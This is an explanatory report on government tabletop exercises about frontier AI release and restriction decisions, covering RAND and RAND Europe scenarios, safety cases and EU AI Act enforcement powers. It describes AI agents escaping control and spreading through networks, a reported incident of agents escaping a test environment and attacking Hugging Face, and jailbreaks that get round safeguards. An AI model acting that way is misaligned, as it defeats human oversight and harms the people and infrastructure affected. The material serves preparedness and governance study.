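# Tabletop exercises on government decisions to release or restrict frontier AI models

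## What officials decide about a frontier model, and how a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people take the roles of decision-makers, receive information about an invented event and work out what they would do. Emergency services have long used these exercises to prepare for floods and epidemics, and defence planners have used them to prepare for wars. In recent years researchers and governments have also run them on artificial intelligence (AI). Senior officials have worked through scenarios involving cyberattacks by AI systems that nobody controls, the escape of an AI-generated virus, and criminals misusing a state-backed AI model.

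A handful of private companies build the most capable AI models and mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Most of these scenarios are about whether a government should step in when it thinks a release is dangerous. It has to decide using technical, incomplete evidence, most of which the company holds.

### Models, releases and the evidence about them

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. An example is a model that can write software, explain a contract and look for security flaws in a computer network about as well as any rival. A program that only reads X-rays doesn't qualify, even if it reads them very well, because it isn't general-purpose.

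*Deployment* means making a model available to users. The developer might give access to a dozen partner firms, offer the model on a public website, or publish its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) for anyone to download. A model with downloadable weights is an *open-weight model*. Its developer cannot withdraw it, because other people have copies on their own machines.

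Before a deployment, the developer may write a *safety case*, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. The idea comes from energy, petrochemicals and transport, where regulators used to check whether a design followed the rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave developers little reason to think comprehensively about safety. With a safety case, the developer must define "safe enough", explain why the evidence shows the system meets that standard, and state the conditions under which the argument stops holding. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe. It is unclear whether this works better than the old rules. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners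 mostly think safety cases are effective, while critics think they create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence either way.

The same paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. The developer sets out to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. It argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities. The case includes test results, a report by outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how far later improvements might raise its abilities. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound, but the sketch gives a fair idea of what an official might receive. Nobody can observe a probability that small, so the official has to judge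 the reasoning that leads from the tests to the number.

Most of the tests are *capability evaluations*, which measure what a model can do, here mainly at dangerous tasks. A tester might build a copy of a company's network, tell the model to break in, and count how many steps of the attack it completes. The count depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model that gets stuck at the second step with one attempt and a plain chat window may complete the attack with hacking tools, better instructions, fifty attempts and a week of computing time. Buhl and colleagues allow for this with a margin. Their imaginary developer assumes a year of improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), plus further training with over a tenth of the computing power of the original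 run. Once real improvements exceed the margin, the approval expires and the developer must write a new safety case, but nobody can know in advance when that will happen.

### The decisions open to a government

Three documents can force a government to decide about a frontier model. One is the safety case, which arrives before release. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and decision-makers then give a "go" or "no go"; a regulator may act as both reviewer and decision-maker. This is probably the most time officials will get to decide, but they are working from an argument written by someone with an interest in release.

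Another is a set of evaluation findings that the developer and the government's own testers dispute. For example, the developer might report that its model failed nearly every stage of a simulated break-in, while government testers, with more tools and more computing time, report that the model succeeded. Both may have described their own test correctly. Officials then have to judge which test is closer to what a determined criminal would do with the model, a question about elicitation that few of them will have faced before. A government without its own testers has no second set of results to compare with the developer's. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which officials had only the developer's assessment to go on.

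The remaining document is an incident report, which officials receive after the model's release. Users may have found a *jailbreak*, a way to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and somebody may already have used it to attack a hospital. The report deals with actual harm, but its information is usually less reliable than a safety case's because its writers are still finding out what happened.

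Officials can respond to any of these documents in roughly five ways. They can allow the deployment as it stands, allow it with conditions, delay it until more test results are in, restrict it to fewer users or functions, or have it withdrawn. Conditions could require the developer to monitor use and check the identity of customers who want the model's hacking abilities. Once an open-weight model is released, officials can no longer restrict or withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

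Every answer except a plain "allow" assumes that someone has *decision authority*, meaning both the legal power and the recognised role to order, block or reverse a deployment. A person can have one without the other. For example, a minister may have a legal power that nobody expects her to use, while an adviser whom everyone follows may have no legal power.

### A tabletop exercise step by step

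RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of AI exercises called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes their format in enough detail for it to serve as a model of this kind of exercise.

The designers begin with an invented situation, called the *scenario*. RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and asks participants to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today. This keeps them from solving the problem with a law or an agency that does not exist. Ten to sixteen people then take *roles*. In the runs that Smith and colleagues report, they played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president. Each player represents the interests of an office but does not have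 to imitate the person who holds it. A *facilitator* leads the discussion while playing the national security adviser, who has called the meeting.

A tabletop exercise proceeds in *turns*, each with its own briefing and decisions. In the *briefing*, an expert presents intelligence reports and public information, and the players may ask questions. The facilitator then leads a *discussion* of the government's goals, its options and the possible consequences of each option. The turn ends with a *decision*, which in RAND's format is a recommendation to the president.

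An *inject* is new information that the organisers give the players during the exercise. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes basic tabletops, in which the scenario stays constant, from more advanced ones, in which written messages, simulated telephone calls or videos change it during play. RAND's main inject opens the second turn, when the crisis usually gets worse or takes an unexpected direction. In an exercise about a release, the inject might be a message that government testers have got round the model's safeguards an hour before the planned announcement.

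The *debriefing* follows the last turn. The facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions given what they now know. In some runs they also "backcast", considering what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion during the exercise, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs and write an *after-action report*. They look for the judgments that decisions depended on, and for the capabilities and *playbooks* that players wished they had. A playbook is a plan, made in advance, for who does what when a given event occurs. In the American emergency-management tradition, FEMA also treats the after-action report as an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions that the organisation is then supposed to carry out.

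A RAND session lasts two hours and requires no preparation from the players because, Smith and colleagues explain, the team wanted to repeat each scenario with many different groups. Players can grasp in two hours that power stations are failing, but they could hardly read a safety case with its annexes. An exercise about a release decision would therefore need either more time or a summary that the players take on trust.

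### Drills and strategy games

FEMA classifies tabletops as discussion-based exercises, in which people talk through plans and policies. In operations-based exercises, they carry out those plans and policies. One type is the drill, in which people practise a single function, usually in a single organisation. For example, a developer's security staff might actually revoke a customer's access and time themselves. In a functional exercise, managers respond to events in real time while the organisers simulate the movement of staff and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations may send real people and equipment to the scene.

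A tabletop exercise is poor evidence of how quickly a decision could be carried out. A player can say that the company would cut off access within an hour, and unless someone in the room knows better, the exercise continues as if it had. If the job would actually take a day, only a drill would show that. A tabletop can show roughly how long the players argue before they agree whom to call, though the facilitator's control of the clock makes even this imprecise.

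In a *strategy game*, two or more teams usually compete under a set of rules, and each team's moves change the position of the others. The designers write the consequences of each move in advance, or an umpire decides them during play. Strategy games and tabletop exercises can overlap. *Red Kraken*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran with members of two congressional committees, is called a tabletop exercise but had two opposing sides. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

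The choice of format matters for exercises about release decisions. In a plain tabletop, the developer is usually just a name in the briefing papers. A real developer would bargain, go to court, or bring the release forward. A game with a team playing the company could include such moves, but then no two games would run alike.

### From nuclear crises to AI

Political-military games at RAND go back to the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces them to RAND's social scientists, whose papers show that they worried more about the ethics of nuclear weapons than the stereotype of cold game theorists suggests.

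The method behind most of today's AI exercises dates from the early 1990s. After the Soviet Union broke up, the US Air Force wanted to know how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports four series of exercises on nuclear crises in the former Soviet Union, the greater Middle East, Korea and South Asia. It lists 239 participants, including Air Force staff, congressional aides, journalists and many RAND employees. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president and wrote him a memo at each step. They began on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, then moved to "the day after" someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered which policies might have made the crisis less likely or less severe.

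Millot and colleagues also explain why they rejected other methods. A literature review would have covered only the small part of the policy world that publishes. Interviews took too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, since the team had no way to draw a random sample. They rejected two-sided games because each game might develop differently, making it hard to compare groups' decisions, and because running the games would distract the researchers from watching the players. In the format they chose, different groups play the same scenario. They meant it to bring out the main schools of thought in Washington and did not claim that the results had statistical weight.

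Intelligence Rising began as free-form role-play in 2018 and became a structured game in 2019, with teams playing states and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports patterns of rivalry, in which races between developers destabilise the situation and corporate and national interests are hard to align. These patterns would be hard to observe in an exercise with a single team of officials. But a game about the whole course of AI development leaves little room to consider whether one ministry should approve one model.

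On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a one-day event in Ottawa that was closer to a seminar than a tabletop exercise. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five futures for 2030, which *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes. In one, AI hardly improves on today's level. In another, advanced but mostly controllable AI leaves society vulnerable. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several rivals, by a single actor, or by nobody. The participants received a background paper in advance and discussed risks and policies, but they did not play ministers who had to reach a decision. The report also separates the technical estimate of a system's benefits and risks, which is work for scientists, from the political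 decision about how much risk society will accept. This distinction applies directly to release decisions, because an official who rules on a safety case has to combine the two.

RAND's Infinite Potential series went back to the fixed scenario. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on the "Day After" method, and the logic is similar, but their exercises have two turns instead of the original three steps, and the "day before" is optional. They use exercises because they think governments probably cannot settle policy in advance for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at every intellectual task), since its effects are too uncertain. They think policy is more likely to take shape in response to crises, which officials can at least practise responding to.

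In October 2025 Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 runs over the previous year, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages about thirteen players. RAND published its first scenario report on Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of this scenario.

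The series has grown since. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants on AI and biological weapons. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses five RAND exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do. By August 2026, RAND's web page on the programme, *"Day After" AGI Games*, put the total at "hundreds" of simulations. That page may count differently from Girven, and the last precise figure is still 52 runs of nine scenarios.

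### What an exercise could add to a reading of the documents

A careful reader of a safety case can judge whether the tests support its claims, whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, and whether the margin for later improvements is wide enough. But the reader can't tell from the document whether anyone in government could act on the answer in time. Suppose the developer commits in the safety case to suspending the model if the government reports a serious jailbreak. In a tabletop exercise, the person playing the interior minister may assume that this decision belongs to the technology minister, who is waiting for the testers, who have no weekend phone number for the company.

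It is easy to overstate what a tabletop exercise reveals, because some of its findings could be reached without one. For example, a lawyer could learn from an afternoon of reading the statutes that no agency has the power to stop a release. A fair assessment would compare what the players found with what a competent person would have found alone with the same papers, but after-action reports rarely do this. The published AI exercises also mostly simulate incidents in which a model already in use is causing harm, and none appears to have asked officials to rule on a full safety case.

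## Ministers face a misused national model: the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Three exercises put officials in a position close to that of a minister deciding about one particular model. RAND Europe ran them in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir and colleagues, who published the findings on 1 July 2026, report that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each session.

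The organisers based the exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the three host countries, nominated people to its advisory panel, which made it hard for the players to dismiss the danger as a think tank's invention. The review recommends no particular policy, so the players had to work out a response themselves.

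The sessions followed the "Day After" method and had two turns. Both turns concerned models already in use, so the players had to decide how to respond to a release that had gone wrong, not whether to approve one.

### Turn 1: criminals exploit a model that the state has funded

At the start of the exercise, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer. The cabinet has to decide whether to act against a company it has presented as a national success.

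The criminal part of this scenario is close to real events. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a May 2026 Google report about criminals who were preparing to attack large numbers of systems through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to develop the attack.

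The national champion is less plausible. According to RAND's *Is Europe Ready for the Rise of AGI*, European models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. But European governments have reasons to want a champion. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urge the EU to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models. A government that follows this advice by funding a domestic developer could end up in the same position as the FlowGPT cabinet.

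Shamir and colleagues report that acting against the developer's interests meant admitting a failure of governance. Ministers would have to explain either why tests done before they funded the company had missed the danger, or why they had promoted a model that nobody independent had examined. A restriction would also drive away customers and reduce the value of something taxpayers had helped to build. Ministers can put off these consequences by treating the attacks as ordinary crime, so the people who have to judge how serious the attacks are have an incentive to play them down.

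This was harder because the players had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves and relied on whatever its developer volunteered. A regulator normally has some reason to distrust a company's optimism about its own product. But ministers who have invested money and reputation in the company would also like to hear that the problem is small, so neither side has much reason to look for bad news.

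State backing gives the government some influence because the developer wants the money. Shamir and colleagues point to public funding and procurement as ways to get more information from a developer. For example, a grant agreement could require the company to report serious misuse within a day and to give government testers access to the model. The ministry could withhold the next payment until the company complied. A health ministry that wants to buy the model for its hospitals could ask for test results before signing.

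These conditions have to be in the contract before the crisis. Once the ministry has made its last payment, it has little left to threaten the company with. Even before that, the developer may doubt that ministers would cut off their own project. A foreign developer that takes no European public money has no such funding to lose. Because European models lag so far behind, a misused frontier model is more likely to come from a foreign company, so turn 1 probably gives ministers more influence than they would have in reality.

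### Turn 2: an open-weight rival appears

In turn 2, the players learn of a competing open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. Shamir and colleagues write that its arrival eliminated the leverage the government had in turn 1. The table shows why, assuming FlowGPT runs on its developer's own computers.

| Measure | FlowGPT | The open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
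| Suspend criminals' accounts | The developer can do this once it has identified them | Criminals can run their own copies without an account |
| Check who may use the hacking functions | The developer can turn away anyone who fails the check | Anyone can download the weights |
| Repair a safeguard after a jailbreak | The developer changes the model for all users at once | Existing copies keep the flaw, and users can strip out safeguards |
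| Watch for signs of an attack | The developer can examine how people use the model | Nobody sees what happens on private machines |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can stop offering downloads, but the copies remain |
| Withhold public money | The developer may depend on it | The state has no grant to withhold |
| Repair weak points in hospitals and power grids | Helps | Helps |

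Nearly everything in the upper rows depends on a company controlling the user's access to the model. Officials can still talk to the rival's developer about its next model or ask websites to stop hosting the current one, and either step might slow the spread.

The rival also weakens the case for restricting FlowGPT. In turn 1, a restriction cost the government money and embarrassed it, but took a tool away from criminals. In turn 2, a restriction does the same harm to the government, but criminals can switch to an equivalent tool, and companies that use FlowGPT to find flaws in their own systems lose it. A player could reasonably conclude that it is too late to restrict FlowGPT.

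Restricting FlowGPT would still hinder criminals who prefer a convenient service to running a large model themselves. RUSI reports that most documented criminal activity so far has used closed models, which suggests that there are many such criminals. This evidence is probably skewed, because developers of closed models can see suspicious use and publish reports about it, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it disrupted a scam network in Cambodia. No developer can see how an open-weight model is used on a private machine, so its misuse would be under-recorded even if it were common.

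The remaining options are mostly defensive. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open-weight models, recommends that national security and cybersecurity agencies have specialised teams to track AI-generated attack code and AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities. It also calls for regular exercises on open-weight misuse and joint drills with other countries. It argues that links between national systems matter, but that each country's own ability to detect and respond has to come first. An official who asked for such a team in turn 2 would be too late, because recruiting and training it takes longer than the crisis lasts.

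Shamir and colleagues report that the players' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Turn 2 makes restricting access much less useful. Simulated attacks are still useful because they reveal which systems an attacker could enter, whatever model the attacker uses. They may also reveal fairly ordinary problems. In *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, Hakmeh (2026) writes that AI has lowered the barrier to entry for attackers, but that most attacks on Europe still exploit old, familiar weaknesses. If so, ministers could reduce the damage considerably by getting known flaws repaired, without settling how capable FlowGPT is.

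### What the players argued about and asked for

Shamir and colleagues list the issues that dominated the discussions and, separately, the priorities they attribute to the participants. Their summary pools the three countries, so it doesn't show what German, Dutch and French officials each wanted. It also describes proposals and disagreements, but not what each cabinet finally decided. The priorities are therefore best read as what the people who ran the sessions thought the players wished they had.

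One disagreement was about whether there was a national crisis. Police and cybersecurity agencies deal with criminal hacking every day without involving the cabinet, so the players had to decide at what pace and scale AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis. They spent time debating this when they could have been responding, and they wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance. For instance, a government might decide that ministers will always meet if three hospitals are attacked simultaneously.

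*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement over where a threshold should lie, or whether events have crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. How serious this problem is depends on what the threshold measures. Officials can count the hospitals that have lost their computers, but if the rule also requires proof that the attackers used FlowGPT, they must again wait for the developer to share evidence.

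Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments decide in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. They rate possible government measures against a wide range of scenarios, then check which look worthwhile under different attitudes to risk. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But mobilising institutions was rated as stopping the crisis outright in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. The team rated only 13 of 65 measures, none more than twice, and presents the numbers as illustrations.

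The players also wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks. One of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, provides this kind of capacity, so it had an interest in the finding. But the players' difficulty was real, because a cabinet that cannot test a model has no good way to check its developer's claim that the attackers could have done the same with a search engine.

European governments are starting with limited resources. RAND puts the funding of the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, at €46 million, against £100 million for the British institute. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the office's evaluation unit. *Getting frontier access* (Grimm) notes that Germany's National Security Council has announced a German AI Security Institute.

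Money and staff will not be enough if developers keep their models away from European testers. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, from the think tank CEPA, deals with Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find exploitable software flaws on its own. It describes a circular problem in which companies can cite the risk of EU regulation to restrict access, and Washington can cite national security to keep it restricted. Because FlowGPT is state-funded, a national institute would at least have a way to get access to it.

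Players also complained that governments knew only what the company chose to share during the exercise, and they wanted a structured flow of information. A legal duty to report incidents would help, but recent experience suggests it would leave gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers already have to report such incidents to the AI Office. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had sent reports, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A contract can't make a developer hand over information it never collected, so a government also has to specify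 what the developer must monitor.

The players found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information than to issue broad public warnings or stay silent. A hospital's technical staff can act on a message that names the software criminals are attacking and the update that fixes it, but not on an announcement that AI has made cyberattacks more dangerous, which may also frighten patients. Targeted warnings require a government to know who is exposed, however, and national agencies had no baseline assessment of how vulnerable critical infrastructure and government systems were, so they could not decide whom to help first. The players therefore asked for systematic reviews of cyberdefence, which a government can begin without waiting for any AI company.

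The players also discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted countries or widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing lets more victims protect themselves, and criminals who use FlowGPT can attack from anywhere. It also reveals to hostile governments which attacks work and which systems are still vulnerable. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers learned from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger together than apart, but this doesn't settle which countries to include. One possible compromise is to send repair instructions to everyone and keep the intelligence about the attackers among allies. The players found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted arrangements that countries could activate quickly.

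The players discussed using the crisis to make lasting changes. An emergency brings attention and money that officials may have requested for years, and the players considered using them for permanent preparations. This might also make it easier to act against the national champion, because a minister who announces a new testing institute along with a restriction can present the failure as the start of a reform.

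### Who could have given the order

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The exercises took place before that date, so the players could not simply have asked the Commission to act. Neither of Shamir and colleagues' lists includes the AI Act, although it now determines much of what a minister in the FlowGPT cabinet could do.

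Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can bring in independent experts to do so, according to a recital in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Their help might make up for some of the AI Office's staff shortage.

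The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the measures that the FlowGPT players would have needed. The Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. For restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, as every measure must be. On paper, the Commission could request FlowGPT's withdrawal without first completing an evaluation, though a company would surely contest a withdrawal based on little evidence.

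The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before taking any of these measures. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. FlowGPT's developer might offer to check the identity of customers who want its hacking functions. This would probably suit a government that wanted to stop the attacks without destroying its national champion.

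Penalties back the power to make these requests, with a maximum fine of 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents.

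A national minister has no equivalent power under the Act. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive authority to supervise and enforce the obligations on general-purpose models. National authorities have a larger role when the problem is a particular AI product. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that they share enforcement of the ban on such images with the AI Office. A German, Dutch or French authority can therefore use the AI Act against an app that undresses people in photographs, but not to order the withdrawal of a frontier model that criminals are using against hospitals.

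Ministers could still have ordered much of what the players asked for. A government can set its own crisis thresholds, review its infrastructure's defences, warn hospitals and fund a testing institute. It can obtain information from FlowGPT's developer if the funding contract allows it. Otherwise, it has to persuade the company or ask the Commission to use its powers. To force a restriction or withdrawal under the AI Act, it has to go through the Commission.

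A government may also be able to act on national security grounds. Article 2 of the Act does not affect member states' responsibilities for national security, and a government could argue that a wave of attacks on power stations falls under them. It would then need a national law that allows it to give orders to an AI developer, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The outcome would be hard to predict, and in a fast-moving crisis ministers might have to act before their lawyers agreed.

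The state could also receive a request itself. Under the European Commission's guidance on general-purpose models, a public authority can be a provider if it develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. Funding and praising a private developer would not make it a provider. A government that commissioned FlowGPT and offered it to the public itself could have to give the Commission documents about the model.

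The same guidance treats free release as placing a model on the market and applies the rules to providers inside and outside the EU. The open-weight rival in turn 2 would therefore come under the Act even if a foreign company gave it away. The Commission could ask that company to stop distributing the model in Europe but could not retrieve copies from criminals' computers.

The Commission's position is less certain before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before market entry, except for tests in real-world conditions, and that experts doubt whether it covers the July incident. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do apply once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this broad reading could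 lead to the first court cases between the Commission and the companies. The dispute does not arise for FlowGPT, because people are already using it, but it would arise if officials wanted to stop a dangerous model before its release.

So far the Commission has used its new powers to ask questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Hardwareluxx reports that by October the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to ECO, it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

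## An attack without a known author: four American exercises on uncontrolled AI agents

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario start with 26 deaths in Los Angeles and no agreed explanation, whereas the cabinets in the European exercises knew which model criminals were using and which company had built it. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with players acting as the Principals Committee that advises the president. Smith and colleagues published the results on 22 October 2025.

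When the committee meets, *AI agents* (programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks on their own) may already be spreading through networks the government does not own. Instead of deciding whether to approve a release, the players have to find a way to stop the agents without knowing who developed them, where they are running or whether anyone can switch them off.

### From an unexplained attack to spreading agents

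Turn 1 takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. Engineers call these *cyber-physical systems* because a software fault can move or break something in the physical world. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries. The government is considering military options against states that might be responsible, and a shutdown of digital systems in case AI agents are involved.

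In this turn, the players have to decide what to do while the attacker is unknown, how to respond to the attack, and how to prevent another.

Turn 2 takes place a week later. The committee learns that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are. The players must then recommend new actions.

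The designers combined the dangers of a large cyberattack that uses AI and the loss of control over a powerful AI system. They reasoned that an escaped agent would at first have to act through computer networks, so some of the same preparations would help against both. They put more weight on loss of control because people who study it often describe the possible harm as very large, although Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how it would happen. Girven says the whole series aims for preparedness, not prediction, so the scenario is not evidence that such an attack is likely.

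The after-action report discusses the four runs together, though it often indicates whether a point came up in every run or only in one or two. It does not include each committee's final advice to the president. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the groups did not face exactly the same exercise.

### Who sat on the committee

RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. It started with offices that deal with AI policy, then added national security agencies whose work AI might affect, and then followed recommendations. Most of the serving officials were civil servants, and several were military officers. The former officials included deputy secretaries from more than one administration. The other participants were analysts from RAND, universities and other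 think tanks. The totals below are sums of RAND's figures.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts. Everyone in run 4 had worked in government, while run 3 had nine junior analysts, one government staff member and no principals. When Smith and colleagues write that players "in all exercises" wanted something, they include run 3, so its makeup affects how much can be concluded from that agreement.

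The report's text doesn't quite match these figures. It states that two of the four groups included current or former principals playing roles they knew from experience, then describes two groups as a mix of former principals and researchers. If those are the other two groups, all four had principals, but the table lists principals in only three, with none in run 3. The difference doesn't affect the main findings, but the table is probably more reliable because it gives a number for each run.

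### Why the response depended on the attacker

In every run, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because they could not choose a response without some view on it. Security officials call this *attribution*. The table lists the causes that Smith and colleagues discuss in most detail and the response that players thought each one required.

| Cause | Response the players favoured | What it requires of China |
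|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait | China is the opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should preferably join |
| A runaway AI agent | Cooperate rapidly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading | China has to help |
| Any of these | Strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate suspect data centres, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles | Nothing |

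The players considered many of the most effective responses mutually exclusive, and these responses conflict mainly in how they treat China. A coalition against terrorists and a joint effort to lock down networks could proceed together, since both would benefit from China's help. But the United States could hardly ask China to open its networks to a joint search for an escaped agent while sending forces towards the Taiwan Strait.

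An example with invented numbers shows how sure the committee should be that China is responsible before mobilising against it. Suppose the committee thinks the chance is 40%, and it can either mobilise against China or ask for its help. Mobilising against an innocent China could start a war, so give that mistake a harm score of 90. Asking a guilty China for help wastes time and reveals weaknesses, so give that mistake a score of 10. The expected harm is 4 from asking for help (40% of 10) and 54 from mobilising (60% of 90). With these scores, the committee should mobilise only if it is more than 90% sure that China is guilty.

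If the committee knew for certain who the attacker was, it would avoid the remaining expected loss of 4. If each day without a targeted response adds a loss of 1, waiting up to four days for the answer is worthwhile. If the committee meanwhile halves the daily damage with protective measures that would be right for any attacker, waiting is worthwhile for up to eight days. In RAND's scenario the answer comes after seven days, but the participants don't know that during turn 1.

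The players called such measures *no-regret* responses. They limit the damage and give the investigators more time. The name is slightly misleading, because a measure can be right whatever the cause and still do harm. For example, isolating a data centre might cut off an attacker but also stop a hospital from reading its patients' records. Planning how to neutralise robots takes few resources, but it protects nobody until someone carries out the plan.

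Fear of another attack made players less willing to wait. In all four runs they wanted to know what else might happen in the coming days, and Smith and colleagues report that this uncertainty drew them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action that would itself be disruptive. In the calculation, they were assigning more harm to each day's delay. This may be reasonable, but it doesn't make anyone surer about who the attacker is, so a frightened committee could act against China on the same evidence it had found too weak the day before.

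Players in every run suggested that the government invest in faster attribution of cyberattacks that use AI. They also wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate. Those questions remain open in turn 2. A runaway agent explains how the attack happened, but it could have come from a Chinese military laboratory, an American company or a criminal group. If it escaped from a Chinese laboratory by accident, Washington would need Beijing's help and also have a serious complaint against it.

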